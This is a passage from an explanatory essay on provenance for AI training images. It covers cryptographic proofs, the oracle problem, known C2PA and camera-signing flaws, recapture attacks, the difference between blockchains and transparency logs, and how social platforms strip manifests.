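Proofs remove the need to trust the data company, but they require trust in other parties. Several of the systems whose proofs are fastest to check rely on public parameters that someone must generate from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Developers reduce this risk by having many people generate the parameters together, or by choosing a system that needs no secret, such as the fastest version of HyperVerITAS. The outsider must also trust whoever wrote the constraints, because a false picture could pass if they left out the limit on a remainder.

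Zhang and colleagues list all the earlier picture systems as handling only lossless formats. If the data company saves the cropped picture as an ordinary JPEG, the compression slightly changes the pixels, so they no longer match the *x* in the proof. The company would have to keep a lossless copy or prove the compression as well. Balan and colleagues found no common standard for distributing proofs outside particular systems such as certain blockchains, so the outsider would need the right software for each system.

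A proof also needs a list of permitted operations, written in advance. Datta and colleagues envisage browsers that accept only the edits that the Associated Press allows its photographers. Nobody has agreed on a similar list for training data. Cropping and shrinking are easy to write as equations, but there is no equation for checking a label such as "protest". Edits that use neural networks can be written as equations, but Kang and colleagues considered that proving them would take a lot of computation.

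Even a permitted edit can mislead. Datta and colleagues describe a photograph of Alice and Bob from which an editor crops out Alice and claims that Bob was alone. In the running example, the original might show twenty people with placards in a corner of an empty square. The data company could crop the picture tightly around them so that they look like part of a large crowd, and still produce a valid proof. With the sizes used above, the outsider could work out that the company had removed more than nine-tenths of the picture, but not that the removed part showed an empty square.

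## The case that a correct history does not make content authentic

A misleading crop leaves a trace in the record, which gives the size and position of the part that the data company kept. Sceptics worry more about what happens before the record begins, such as the photographer paying twenty friends to wave placards. A blockchain, a manifest, a transparency log and a zero-knowledge proof would all preserve the staged picture as faithfully as a real one, and stronger cryptography would only make the false history harder to alter.

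### The oracle problem

Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem. A smart contract can read only what is on its own blockchain, so a person, company or device, called an oracle, has to enter any facts about the outside world. For example, a contract might insure a farmer against drought and pay out if less than 20 millimetres of rain falls in June. A weather station reports 12 millimetres. The blockchain's computers can agree on who sent the figure, when it arrived and whether it triggers a payment, but they can't check how much rain fell, because they have only the station's figure. If somebody had covered the rain gauge and at least 20 millimetres had actually fallen, the contract would still pay the farmer, even though every computer had followed the rules.

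In the running example, the agency is the oracle for the protest. The sceptics' argument goes like this:

1. Every check in these systems compares one piece of data with another, such as a file with its hash or a cropped picture with a signed original.
2. A check can therefore show only that a later entry is consistent with earlier ones.
3. A provenance graph is finite and has no cycles, so anyone who follows it backwards eventually reaches an entry with no parents.
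4. There is nothing earlier to compare this first entry with. Its connection to the event depends on a person's word or a device's design.
5. A staged protest and a real one can both produce a first entry with a genuine camera, a valid signature and an accurate time. A program that reads only the record has to give the same answer for both.

The first three steps follow from how the systems work. Engineers who disagree with the conclusion mostly dispute the fourth step, and try to build devices whose first entry is more reliable evidence than a person's claim.

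Outside facts also enter later in the history. An employee who labels a picture "protest" is a new oracle, and a training set of a million hand-labelled pictures depends on a million human judgements, even if every photograph is genuine.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a valid record should change the outsider's mind:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{valid record} \mid \text{content is authentic})}{P(\text{valid record} \mid \text{content is not authentic})}$$

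A valid signature can be strong evidence that a picture came from a camera without being evidence that the protest was real. If staged pictures have valid signatures as often as real ones, the fraction is 1 and the signature doesn't change the odds that the protest was real. If the outsider only wants to know whether a camera took the picture, and half of all photographs have a valid camera signature compared with 1% of AI-generated pictures, the fraction is 50 and even odds become 50 to 1.

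The two sides also use the word "authentic" differently. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a review from Microsoft, contrast AI-generated media with authentic content captured by cameras and microphones. By that standard, a photograph of the twenty friends is authentic. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, instead ask whether content truthfully represents real events. They say that C2PA was never designed to establish this and that its promoters have sometimes overstated what it delivers. Some products avoid such overstatement. Google Messages now displays manifests, but Sood (2026) points out in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that it shows only a file's history, not whether the content is real.

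### Nikon, Google and the BBC

In August 2025, Nikon announced an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Within days, a flaw in the camera's software became known, and Adam Horshack showed that he could make the camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon suspended the service and later revoked the certificates, although some checking software still accepted them.

Google's phones seemed a harder target because the Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) described this as the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme. In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that checking software identified as an unedited photograph from that app. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) also presented a video that YouTube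 had labelled "captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it. Google apparently removed the label, and Buchanan put up another video.

Buchanan never extracted the phone's signing key. The security chip kept the key secret but signed whatever the compromised phone gave it. Google accepted that the vulnerability was real but classed it as infeasible to fix, because a proper remedy would mean redesigning Android's software. Most people won't break into their own phones to fake a picture, but Buchanan argues that governments and phone-forensics companies collect unpublished flaws for such purposes, and that they, above all, should not be able to forge a signature.

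These two cases show that a camera can be a bad oracle, but a better camera might have prevented both. The BBC's experience is stronger evidence for the sceptics. In March 2024, its fact-checking team, BBC Verify, launched a feature that used manifests to show where its news material came from. Outside analysts showed that somebody had dubbed recycled gunfire over one of the featured videos, which was about gang violence in Haiti. Over 48 hours, the BBC replaced the video with three altered versions without announcing the changes, and removed the earlier manifests. It published a correction on 28 March and muted the passage. It also halted the wider launch and began calling the feature a pilot.

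The BBC, a reputable publisher with specialist staff, vouched for a video with a false soundtrack. This happened without anyone breaking a signature or taking over a device. A blockchain entry or a proof of every later edit would have preserved the false gunfire too.

### Signing inside the sensor

On most phones, a picture passes through a lot of software before anything signs it, and an attacker can swap the picture at any point before then. An attested sensor signs the pixels itself. Apple (2026) published the design of such a system, Reference Image, in September, shortly after announcing it for the iPhone 18 Pro.

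During manufacture, each camera sensor generates its own private key, which never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies the matching public key. When the photographer turns on reference mode, the camera restarts in a state where its firmware can't change the pixels. The sensor signs the raw data as soon as it captures it, so the phone's operating system can't alter the pixels without invalidating the signature. A separate security chip signs details that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the zoom. This prevents the kind of forgery that Buchanan produced on Android, as long as the sensor itself isn't compromised.

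Apple also narrows down when the picture could have been taken. The phone fetches a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and includes the latest one with the picture. Nobody could have had that token before Apple issued it, so it sets the earliest possible time. After taking the picture, the phone fetches another token, which sets the latest possible time. If the tokens are from 14:00 and 14:20, the photographer took the picture between those times. A phone that was offline all afternoon would give a much wider range.

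The raw data isn't viewable, so Apple calls it a digital negative. If the photographer wants to publish it, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, which confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together. The servers then do the minimum processing needed to make it viewable and sign the result. The photographer can still edit the ordinary version, but anything removed from it remains in the signed reference image. If the agency released the reference image of the protest, the outsider could see the empty square that the data company had cropped out.

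Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, considers this the most reliable method of capture so far. Gregory has worked on such tools for more than a decade at WITNESS, a human rights organisation. Apple also runs an AI model that checks whether the raw data looks like the output of one of its sensors. If a sensor's pictures drift too far from what they should look like, Apple can revoke them all. Apple keeps the model's workings secret to stop forgers from studying them, so outsiders have to trust the model's results.

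Apple's public claims go further than its design. Apple advertises that customers can prove a photograph's authenticity, but in its technical description, "semantic authenticity" means that the picture faithfully shows what the sensor captured. A photograph of the twenty friends would pass that test, and a photograph of a television screen might too.

### Photographing a screen

A forger can display a fake picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The camera works correctly and the signature is valid. Security researchers call this a recapture attack. Before Apple's launch, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control over its hardware and software would push forgers towards such attacks. According to Gregory, Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026)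 reported that developers raised the same problem and questioned how far the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's servers.

People are bad at spotting these pictures. For *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) showed 43 adults 16 photographs each, half of them originals and half recaptured from a large, high-quality television. The participants knew that some were recaptures and had read a definition of the term. They classified 50.15% correctly (95% confidence interval 45.88% to 54.42%), which is no better than chance. They were students from one university, with an average age of 24, but there is little reason to expect older viewers who hadn't been warned to do better.

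Depth sensors detect recaptures much better than people do. The Scoop system measures the distance to each part of the scene and compares these measurements with depths that a model estimates from the picture alone. If the camera was pointing at a television showing a street, the estimated depths vary but the measured depths are flat. Liu and colleagues tested this on 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes. On an iPhone 14 Pro, it was up to 94.81% accurate, with a false-positive rate as low as 0.02%. On a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, accuracy was 74.03% and the false-positive rate was 17.78%.

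The phones' depth sensors reached only about eight metres, and the tests didn't cover anything farther away. Much of a street protest would be beyond that range. The system also can't detect a forged contract shown on a screen, since a real contract is flat too, and it would fail against a fake scene built in three dimensions. Sony already includes depth data in its scheme. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes how Sony's cameras record the data together with a signature when the photographer presses the shutter.

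Even a perfect depth sensor would not detect that the protest was staged, because the friends and their placards are solid objects at the right distances. Better sensors make forgery harder by limiting it to scenes that somebody has physically arranged in front of a lens, but they don't solve the oracle problem.

### More witnesses and bigger penalties

Some blockchain systems deal with unreliable oracles by consulting several and taking the majority answer. For the protest, the oracles would have to be people who were in the square. The computers that run the ledger or co-sign a log's roots would not qualify, because they can confirm only that the agency made an entry.

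Suppose that five photographers each independently have a 10% chance of being wrong about whether the protest was real. The chance that at least three of them are wrong is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.1^{i} \times 0.9^{5-i} \approx 0.0086$$

or less than 1%. But the organiser of a staged protest would try to fool them all at once. If there is a 5% chance that the whole event is a convincing performance, the chance of a wrong majority rises to about 5.8%, and adding more photographers can never bring it below 5%. What matters most is how independent the witnesses are. A photographer who came upon the scene by accident and took a wide shot from a balcony would be worth more than ten who came because the organiser invited them.

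The data company could likewise ask several employees to label each picture, which would catch slips and careless work. However, they would all see the same small crop, so they would probably all call the staged scene a protest.

Penalties work on motives instead. A ledger could require the agency to pay a deposit, which it would lose if somebody proved its description false. If a false description earns the agency a gain *G*, and there is a probability *q* that somebody exposes it, lying doesn't pay on average when the deposit *D* satisfies

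$$qD > G$$

If a dramatic picture earns an extra $500 and the agency has a 2% chance of getting caught, the deposit has to exceed $25,000. Few agencies could tie up that much money for each picture. An agency could put up one deposit for its whole archive, but it could then plan a single lie profitable enough to justify risking the deposit. A smart contract also can't decide whether the protest was staged, so the penalty depends on another oracle, such as a court or a panel of experts.

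Penalties are more practical for facts that an auditor can check later. If the data company claims to have a licence, the auditor can ask the agency. If it claims that it didn't scrape a picture, the auditor may find an older copy on a website. The auditor would have a much harder time finding out years later whether a small crowd was sincere.

### Who answers for a false entry

Many supporters of provenance accept most of this argument and defend provenance as a way to hold people responsible. Footen, Silverman and Michael (*Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem*, 2026) argue that it makes content more transparent and easier to defend, but that people still have to decide for themselves what to believe.

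If one of the twenty friends admits two years later that the photographer paid them, the record becomes useful. The agency can't easily deny that it described the picture as a street protest, because its signature covers the description. The data company can show that the description came with the picture. If the developer registered its training sets, the regulator can find which ones contain the picture. The records didn't help uncover the deception, but they show who made the false statement and who merely passed it on.

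This kind of accountability depends on knowing who is responsible for a picture, but the best evidence from a sensor may not identify anyone. Every picture from Apple's system has the same Apple signature, so an observer can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone. That protects someone who photographs a protest under a dictatorship, but it also means that nobody in particular is accountable for a staged picture unless the agency signs it as well.

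The developer may care less than the regulator about whether the protest was staged, because a model can learn to draw protests from pictures of actors with placards. The developer may worry more about filling its training set with generated pictures, and camera signatures offer some protection against that even if people can forge them. Liu and colleagues point out that software can produce purely digital fakes in huge numbers, whereas a recapture requires someone to set up a screen and a camera. Recapture is therefore a slow way to contaminate a set of a million pictures. A compromised phone that signs any file it receives removes most of that protection.

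### Valid records, missing records and the liar's dividend

Viewers may wrongly take a valid record as proof that the content is true, or a missing one as a sign that it is fake. Golaszewski and colleagues fear both mistakes, and they advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence until its developers fix its security flaws. The recapture experiment shows why trusting a valid record too much would be dangerous, since viewers could not rely on their own eyes to catch the mistake. But its participants saw no provenance labels, so it didn't measure whether a valid signature makes people more trusting or a missing one makes them more suspicious.

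The more common signatures are, the more suspicious viewers should be of a picture without one. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) argues that once all real photographs have a signature, nobody will need to prove that a picture is AI-generated. It criticises Samsung for doing the reverse with the Galaxy S25, which added manifests only to pictures edited with AI. The table below tests this argument with Bayes' rule. It assumes that a picture is equally likely to be a photograph or AI-generated before anyone checks for a signature, and that 1% of generated pictures have a forged one.

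| Share of photographs with a signature | Odds if the signature is valid | Odds if there is no signature |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 to 1 that it is a photograph | About even |
| 50% | 50 to 1 that it is a photograph | About 2 to 1 that it is generated |
| 99% | 99 to 1 that it is a photograph | 99 to 1 that it is generated |

At 5% adoption, a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery. PetaPixel's argument becomes convincing only when nearly everyone signs. By then, honest photographers who use old cameras or remove the manifest for safety would look like forgers.

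This could help people who want to deny real evidence, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The more fakes there are, the easier it is for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, warns that societies may reach a point where people believe convincing fakes, or where they believe nothing. Ferrara recommends provenance alongside other measures, such as better procedures in courts and newsrooms. A signed original can refute a false denial if the owner still has it. But a liar can strip the manifest from a genuine picture, circulate that copy and point out that it has no record.

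Broadcasters increasingly want manifests for the first of these purposes. 小寺 (Kodera, 2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* that people once expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that the main task is now to sign genuine footage, because generated video has become so hard to recognise by eye. Ukraine's public broadcaster began using manifests in July 2026.

AI detectors can also strengthen a false denial. In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted them said they weren't. Until Google updated the detector after the investigation, anyone who wanted to dismiss the pictures could have cited its results.

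## What does a blockchain add to signatures and timestamps?

No ledger can show whether the protest was real, so the argument for a blockchain depends on the cheating it can prevent afterwards. Signatures, timestamp authorities and transparency logs already prevent some of it, usually for less money. Comparing the tools on seven ways to cheat shows what a blockchain adds. The comparison assumes that the companies sign their entries whichever tool they use.

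### Seven ways to cheat

Suppose the data company labelled the picture "riot" and, after a complaint, wants to change the label to "protest". Nobody else can change the signed label, but the company can sign a new one and delete the old. A timestamp authority would give the new label a later date, but this reveals the replacement only if the outsider asks for a timestamp from when the picture was first labelled. In a log or on a blockchain, the old entry stays visible, and the company can only add a correction after it.

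The company might also put a false date on the new label. Signatures alone don't prevent this, but a timestamp authority does if it is honest and keeps its key safe. A log's operator can't add an entry under a root that other people have already saved, and on a public blockchain no single party sets the date.

A blockchain is most useful against a company that shows different histories to different people. A timestamp authority will stamp two contradictory records, because it receives only their hashes. A log's operator can keep two versions of the log's hash tree undetected unless users or witnesses compare the root hashes. Wüst and Gervais point out in *Do you need a Blockchain?* that observers of a central system may have entirely different views of it, while observers of a distributed ledger eventually share one view, apart from the newest blocks. But an outsider has to check the chain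 itself, because a company that displays the entries on its own website can choose what to show.

A log or blockchain stops the data company from dropping an entry later, whereas a publisher can strip the old manifests out of a file. Smart contracts can also make one step depend on another, as in Oda's scheme, which cuts off deliveries to customers who don't report their models. But if the data company never records the crop, no tool will reveal that it happened.

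Someone who scrapes the agency's picture could register it first. The agency can prove it had the picture first if it timestamped the picture before publishing it, and it may spot the false entry because the ledger is public. But a contract that recognises only the first registration, like the one Lüthi and colleagues wrote, would accept the scraper's registration and not the agency's.

A thief with the agency's key can sign anything. A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), a computer-security project, describes how timestamps limit the damage. The notice that revokes the key gives the time of the last signature known to be genuine. Software still accepts signatures with earlier timestamps, preferably with a warning, and rejects later ones. The agency then has to re-sign whatever it released after the theft. With a public ledger, the agency can also search for entries it didn't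 make, and may discover the theft that way.

Against false data, such as a staged protest, all four tools do little more than preserve evidence of who entered it.

| Way to cheat | Signatures alone | With a timestamp authority | With a transparency log | With a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter an old record | Stops everyone except the signer | Gives the new version a later date | Exposes the change | Exposes the change |
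| Backdate a record | No help | Stops it if the authority is honest | Stops it once others have saved a root | Stops it, to within hours on Bitcoin |
| Show people different histories | No help | No help | Exposes it if users or witnesses compare roots | Stops it for anyone who checks the chain |
| Omit a step | No help | No help | Preserves steps already entered | Same, and a contract can demand a step |
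| Register another's work first | No help | Helps an owner who stamped earlier | Same, and the owner can find the false entry | Same as a log |
| Sign with a stolen key | No help | Separates signatures made before and after the theft | Same, and the owner can find the thief's entries | Same as a log |
| Enter false data | Identifies the signer | Adds a date | Adds a public copy | Same as a log |

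The log and the blockchain differ mainly in how many participants must collude to falsify the record. A log's operator needs only a few dishonest witnesses to show different users different histories, while an attacker needs most of the Bitcoin network's computing power to reliably rewrite old entries. A log's operator can also refuse an entry or go out of business, whereas many independent computers can accept entries on a public blockchain.

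### Which of C2PA's flaws a public record would fix

C2PA is a good practical test because companies already use it and researchers have attacked it. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues published a study of its specification, several validators (programs that check manifests) and its conformance programme. The study included the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols, in which the researchers examined a mathematical model of the protocols for possible attacks.

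They read C2PA as claiming only two goals, that validators can detect changes to a manifest and that they can detect changes to the protected parts of a file. They added three goals they consider essential: the signer and the validator should agree on the timestamp, validators should agree with one another, and a change to any bit of the file should be detectable. They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five goals.

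The timestamp problem is the one a public record would fix most directly. In C2PA, the timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so anyone can remove it and attach another. An honest timestamp authority issues only current times, so the replacement would make a picture look newer. Someone could use this to pass off an old protest as this week's. If the agency had entered its signature in a public ledger on the day it signed the picture, the ledger would still show the original date. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest a simpler fix: putting timestamped statements inside the data that the agency signs.

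A ledger would help less with the parts of a file that C2PA's hash can leave out. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the picture's location in one of those parts. The researchers changed the location, and a conforming validator displayed the false one. In October, Buchanan showed in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026) that a dishonest signer can exploit the same feature. He published a picture of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers and a valid timestamp from hours before the draw. The hash didn't cover the picture's contents, so he could edit them after the draw.

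Putting that manifest's hash on a blockchain would have made no difference, because the manifest would have had the same gap. A hash of the complete file would have exposed the edit, but a timestamp authority could have stamped that hash just as well. Banning signers from leaving parts of a file out of the hash isn't practical, because some formats need it. PNG files, for example, contain checksums that change when software inserts a manifest. Buchanan recommends that C2PA specify which parts of each format a signer may leave out and require validators to enforce the list.

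Some signed files also stop validating when certificates expire. Golaszewski and colleagues found that a picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, software can keep validating a signature indefinitely if the signature has a trusted timestamp. A ledger entry could likewise show that a signature existed while its certificate was valid, but only to a validator that accepts ledger entries as evidence.

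The other two flaws are in the checking software. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, because the only permitted method queries an online service, which reveals what the user is looking at. C2PA forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which Golaszewski and colleagues say are better for privacy. More than six months after Nikon revoked its camera's certificate, one conforming validator still accepted the forged Nikon picture and another rejected it, but neither mentioned the revocation. Even if a blockchain held a perfect list of revoked certificates, these programs could still fail to check it.

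C2PA says its conformance programme "guarantees interoperability across products", but the Nikon result seems to conflict with this. Golaszewski and colleagues say certification relies largely on what vendors report about themselves and doesn't involve examining source code.

C2PA doesn't seem to have answered the study directly. Its closest response was an announcement that it had updated how it validates data and detects tampering. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

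### When the blockchain itself fails

Bitcoin's size makes its old entries very hard to rewrite, but a registry on a smaller chain has much less protection. If a proof-of-work chain used Bitcoin's hash function but had a thousandth of its computing power, a company with 1% of Bitcoin's power could switch its machines over and have ten times the power of the chain's honest computers. In August 2020, attackers replaced thousands of recent blocks on Ethereum Classic, a small offshoot of Ethereum.

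An agency that lost its entry this way could register the same hash again, but the later date could make it lose a dispute over who registered first.

People can also abandon a chain. Anyone could still check that the blocks in a surviving copy fit together, but without honest computers adding to the chain, a forger could take as long as necessary to build a rival version. To know which copy was real, the outsider would need a separate record of the hash of a block near the end of the chain, perhaps on Bitcoin or in a newspaper.

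The main danger in a permissioned blockchain is that members collude. Suppose that the agency, the data company, the developer and an auditor run one together, and each block needs three votes. The data company and the developer both profit from hiding unlicensed use, so they vote for two conflicting blocks. They send one to the agency and the other to the auditor, who each add the third vote. This creates two complete histories, which the blockchain was supposed to prevent. The deception lasts only until the agency and the auditor compare their blocks, and the double votes then prove who cheated.

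If the auditor also colludes, the three can replace the whole history, and the agency's old copy may be the only evidence against them. The members could guard against this by posting the hash of their latest block on a public blockchain every day, while they are still on good terms.

Lost keys are a more ordinary problem. If the agency loses the key that controls its entries, outsiders can still check them, but the agency can't update them or grant anyone access. With C2PA, it would get a new certificate. On a blockchain, nobody can replace the key unless the contract allows it, and anyone who can replace keys can abuse that power.

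### An operator who credits the wrong author

When a registry submits entries for its users, every entry comes from the operator's wallet, so the blockchain alone doesn't show whether a user requested an entry or the operator invented it. Users therefore have to trust the operator to name the right author. *Trustless Provenance Trees*, written by the founder of one such registry, AnchorRegistry, tries to remove the need for that trust.

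The proposed solution is a secret number *K*, which the agency's browser generates and never sends to the operator. If the agency's first entry has the identifier *R* and a later one has $C_i$, the browser computes

$$T = H(K \,\|\, R), \qquad \Phi_i = H(K \,\|\, C_i)$$

where ‖ means joining two values together. The operator publishes $T$ and $\Phi_i$ with the entries. To prove that it requested them, the agency reveals *K*, and anyone can repeat the hashing.

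The paper then considers an agency that requests an entry and falsely accuses the operator of inventing it. If the agency reveals *K*, it proves its own accusation false. If it refuses, according to the paper, its accusation amounts to claiming that somebody has broken the hash function, so nobody should believe it. From this and similar cases, the paper concludes that honesty is the unique Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own.

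This conclusion depends on five assumptions:

- Nobody can reverse the hash function.
- *K* never leaves the user's browser.
- Every entry has a unique identifier.
- Only the operator's wallets can write to the registry.
- The contract rejects any content entry whose $\Phi_i$ is zero.

The second assumption is weak if the operator's own web page supplies the code that generates *K*. But the argument fails even if all five assumptions hold, because the agency may never have had the secret. The operator can choose its own number *K′*, compute $H(K' \,\|\, C_i)$ and publish a false entry in the agency's name. The contract will accept the entry because the result isn't zero. The agency can't produce *K′*, so by the paper's reasoning nobody should believe its complaint, even though the complaint is true.

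The agency is better off if the operator adds the false entry to a tree that the agency already owns, because it can then reveal its real *K* and show that the entry doesn't match. But a dishonest agency could create the same mismatch by using a different secret for one of its own entries, then blame the operator. The operator can't detect the mismatch beforehand without knowing *K*. The paper assumes that the operator never learns *K*, yet elsewhere it relies on the operator to make this check to keep strangers' entries out of a user's tree.

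The game theory has a gap as well. The paper gives no figures for what an accusation might gain or cost. If a failed accusation costs nothing, accusing is no worse than staying silent, and honesty is not the only equilibrium. If people believe the accusation with probability *p*, a success is worth *g* and a failure costs *c*, then lying pays whenever

$$pg > (1-p)c$$

With a 10% chance of success, the gain only has to be more than nine times the cost.

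Ordinary signatures would work better. The agency could sign each entry with its own key and let the operator pay the fee. The contract could check the signature before accepting the entry. The agency would never have to reveal its signing key, whereas once it reveals *K*, anyone can compute matching values for new entries. The outsider would still need a certificate to link the signing key to the agency, just as they would need some evidence of who had *K*.

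The paper also treats the first registered root as the legitimate one, which would favor a scraper who registered before the agency did. Wüst and Gervais count an early entry as evidence of ownership only if nobody else can show that the work was published earlier.

AnchorRegistry gets one clear benefit from its blockchain. The operator can hide an entry and all its descendants from the registry's own index, but anyone can still rebuild the full registry from the public chain.

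### Whether the three companies need one

Wüst and Gervais offer a flow chart for deciding whether a project needs a blockchain at all. *SoK* (2019), a survey of possible uses for the technology, notes that another review compared it favourably with 30 similar charts. For the protest picture, the answers are as follows:

| Question | Answer for the protest picture |
|---|---|
| Do you need to store data? | Yes, the history of each picture |
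| Is there more than one writer? | Yes, all three companies |
| Can you use a trusted third party that is always online? | Possibly. If so, don't use a blockchain |
| Are all the writers known? | Yes, so there is no need for a chain that anyone may write to |
| Do the writers all trust one another? | No, so use a permissioned blockchain |
| Does the public need to check it? | Yes, so let outsiders read it |

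The chart therefore leads either to no blockchain or to a permissioned one that anyone can read. Ethereum would make sense if those writing to the blockchain were a million photographers not identified in advance. IBis would fail the chart's last question because it shows each company only its own entries.

The answer depends on whether the companies can agree on a third party to trust. They might accept a trade body, or they might suspect it of favouring its largest member. The chart omits transparency logs with independent witnesses, which require much less trust in the operator than an ordinary database does. Such a log is probably enough for three companies that know each other's identities and can take disputes to court.

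Wüst and Gervais's closest example is the supply chain, where they doubt that a blockchain is useful. They argue that if the companies don't trust the employees who record each delivery, any of the data may be false, and if they do, a shared database is enough. This argument is too simple for the protest picture, which the data company may label honestly in March and have no reason to lie about until somebody complains two years later. The agency can trust the original entry and still want to stop the company from changing it.

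*A Decision Framework for Blockchain Adoption* (2022) makes a related objection to such charts. It argues that a blockchain makes sense when several parties must decide which data anyone may alter, regardless of how many of them write it. By that standard, three companies writing to one log wouldn't need a blockchain if they were content to let the log's operator control changes.

Gerard (2018) went further than Wüst and Gervais in a reply with the same title as their paper, *Do you need a Blockchain?* He thinks append-only ledgers deserve wider use but distributing them is largely superfluous, because real projects almost always have a trusted party or an administrator. AnchorRegistry does, but it is less clear that an agency and a developer suing each other would have one or the other.

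### Records that outlast their algorithms

A dispute over training data could come up decades later, when today's algorithms may no longer be safe. MD5, a once-common hash function, is already unsafe because people can make two different pictures with the same MD5 hash. A large enough quantum computer could also break the signature methods in common use by working out a private key from its public key, which would let the computer's owner sign as the agency.

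Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described the remedy in 1992, which is to stamp the record again before the old algorithm fails. If $c_1$ is the old timestamp and $H_{\text{new}}$ is a stronger hash function, the new timestamp is

$$c_2 = \text{Stamp}\big(H_{\text{new}}(\text{file},\ c_1)\big)$$

It has to cover the file as well as $c_1$. Otherwise, someone who later found a second file with the same hash under the old function could claim that $c_1$ belonged to that file. As with a stolen key, the genuine record is safe because it has a reliable date from before the function was broken.

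C2PA's software already has part of what this requires. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0* documents an assertion that attaches timestamps to named manifests. If the old hash function is the weak part, the companies must also hash the pictures again. A million pictures need only one new timestamp, on the root of a new Merkle tree, but the companies must read every file to build that tree. If the data company deleted its unlabelled crop after delivery, it can't renew the record of that step.

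New signatures need algorithms that can resist quantum computers. One is ML-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has standardised as FIPS 204, according to AppleMagazine. C2PA's format can carry ML-DSA signatures, the smallest of which take up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. Signing a million pictures separately would therefore take 2.4 gigabytes instead of 64 megabytes. That is small compared with the pictures themselves, but it is a lot to add to a blockchain whose members all store every byte. Putting the pictures' hashes in a Merkle tree and signing only its root would require just one signature for all of them.

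An authority's timestamps are signatures too, so the companies must renew old ones before anyone can forge the authority's signature with an old date. A permissioned blockchain has the same weakness, because its members agree by signing votes. Someone who recovered the members' old keys could write an entire false history. Bitcoin's dates, like the ones Surety printed in *The New York Times*, depend on hashes, which quantum computers are expected to weaken far less than signatures.

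## Does the record stay linked to the content?

Renewing old timestamps keeps a record valid, but the record is useless if nobody can tell which picture it belongs to. Suppose a newspaper licenses the protest picture from the agency and posts it on a social network. The network shrinks and recompresses the picture and removes the manifest. Someone then scrapes that copy for a training set. The agency still has the manifest, which includes its refusal to allow generative training, and a ledger may hold the manifest's hash. But nothing in the scraped file links it to the manifest or the hash.

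### Exact and approximate links

A hard binding can't repair the link, because recompression changes the file's hash even if the picture looks the same. A soft binding tolerates such changes. It can be a watermark (a faint pattern hidden in the pixels) or a perceptual fingerprint (a short code calculated from the picture's appearance). The agency has to add a watermark before it releases a picture, but anyone can fingerprint a picture already in circulation.

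This tolerance allows false matches. C2PA warns that soft bindings may link one manifest to several files, or one file to several manifests. Two photographers standing side by side at the protest could take different pictures with the same fingerprint. An attacker can also adjust an unrelated picture until its fingerprint matches. C2PA therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one and recommends checking every match, for instance by showing a person a thumbnail of the original.

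### What happens on social networks

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) tested whether platforms keep the record. Reporters made a clip with OpenAI's video generator Sora, confirmed that it contained a manifest, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip wasn't real, in a description that they had to open. One clip can't give a precise failure rate, but the result suggests that platforms normally removed manifests. The version of Sora for software developers didn't add a manifest.

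That month, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, reported the results of its own larger audit. Over three weeks, it had published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

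Many of these failures happened because generators wrote to fields that some platforms didn't read, as IPTC explained after Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026. Meta's generator put the source type in ordinary photo metadata. OpenAI and Google put it in C2PA manifests, but used different versions of the standard. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only the manifests. Pinterest read both but recognised OpenAI's manifests and not Google's. In the second audit, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content Indicator posted, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

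Instagram had improved a great deal by September. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 files with ten generators and uploaded them to four platforms. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable marks. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%): 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. TikTok and YouTube both say they check for C2PA data, but neither labelled OpenAI's files, which contained C2PA data.

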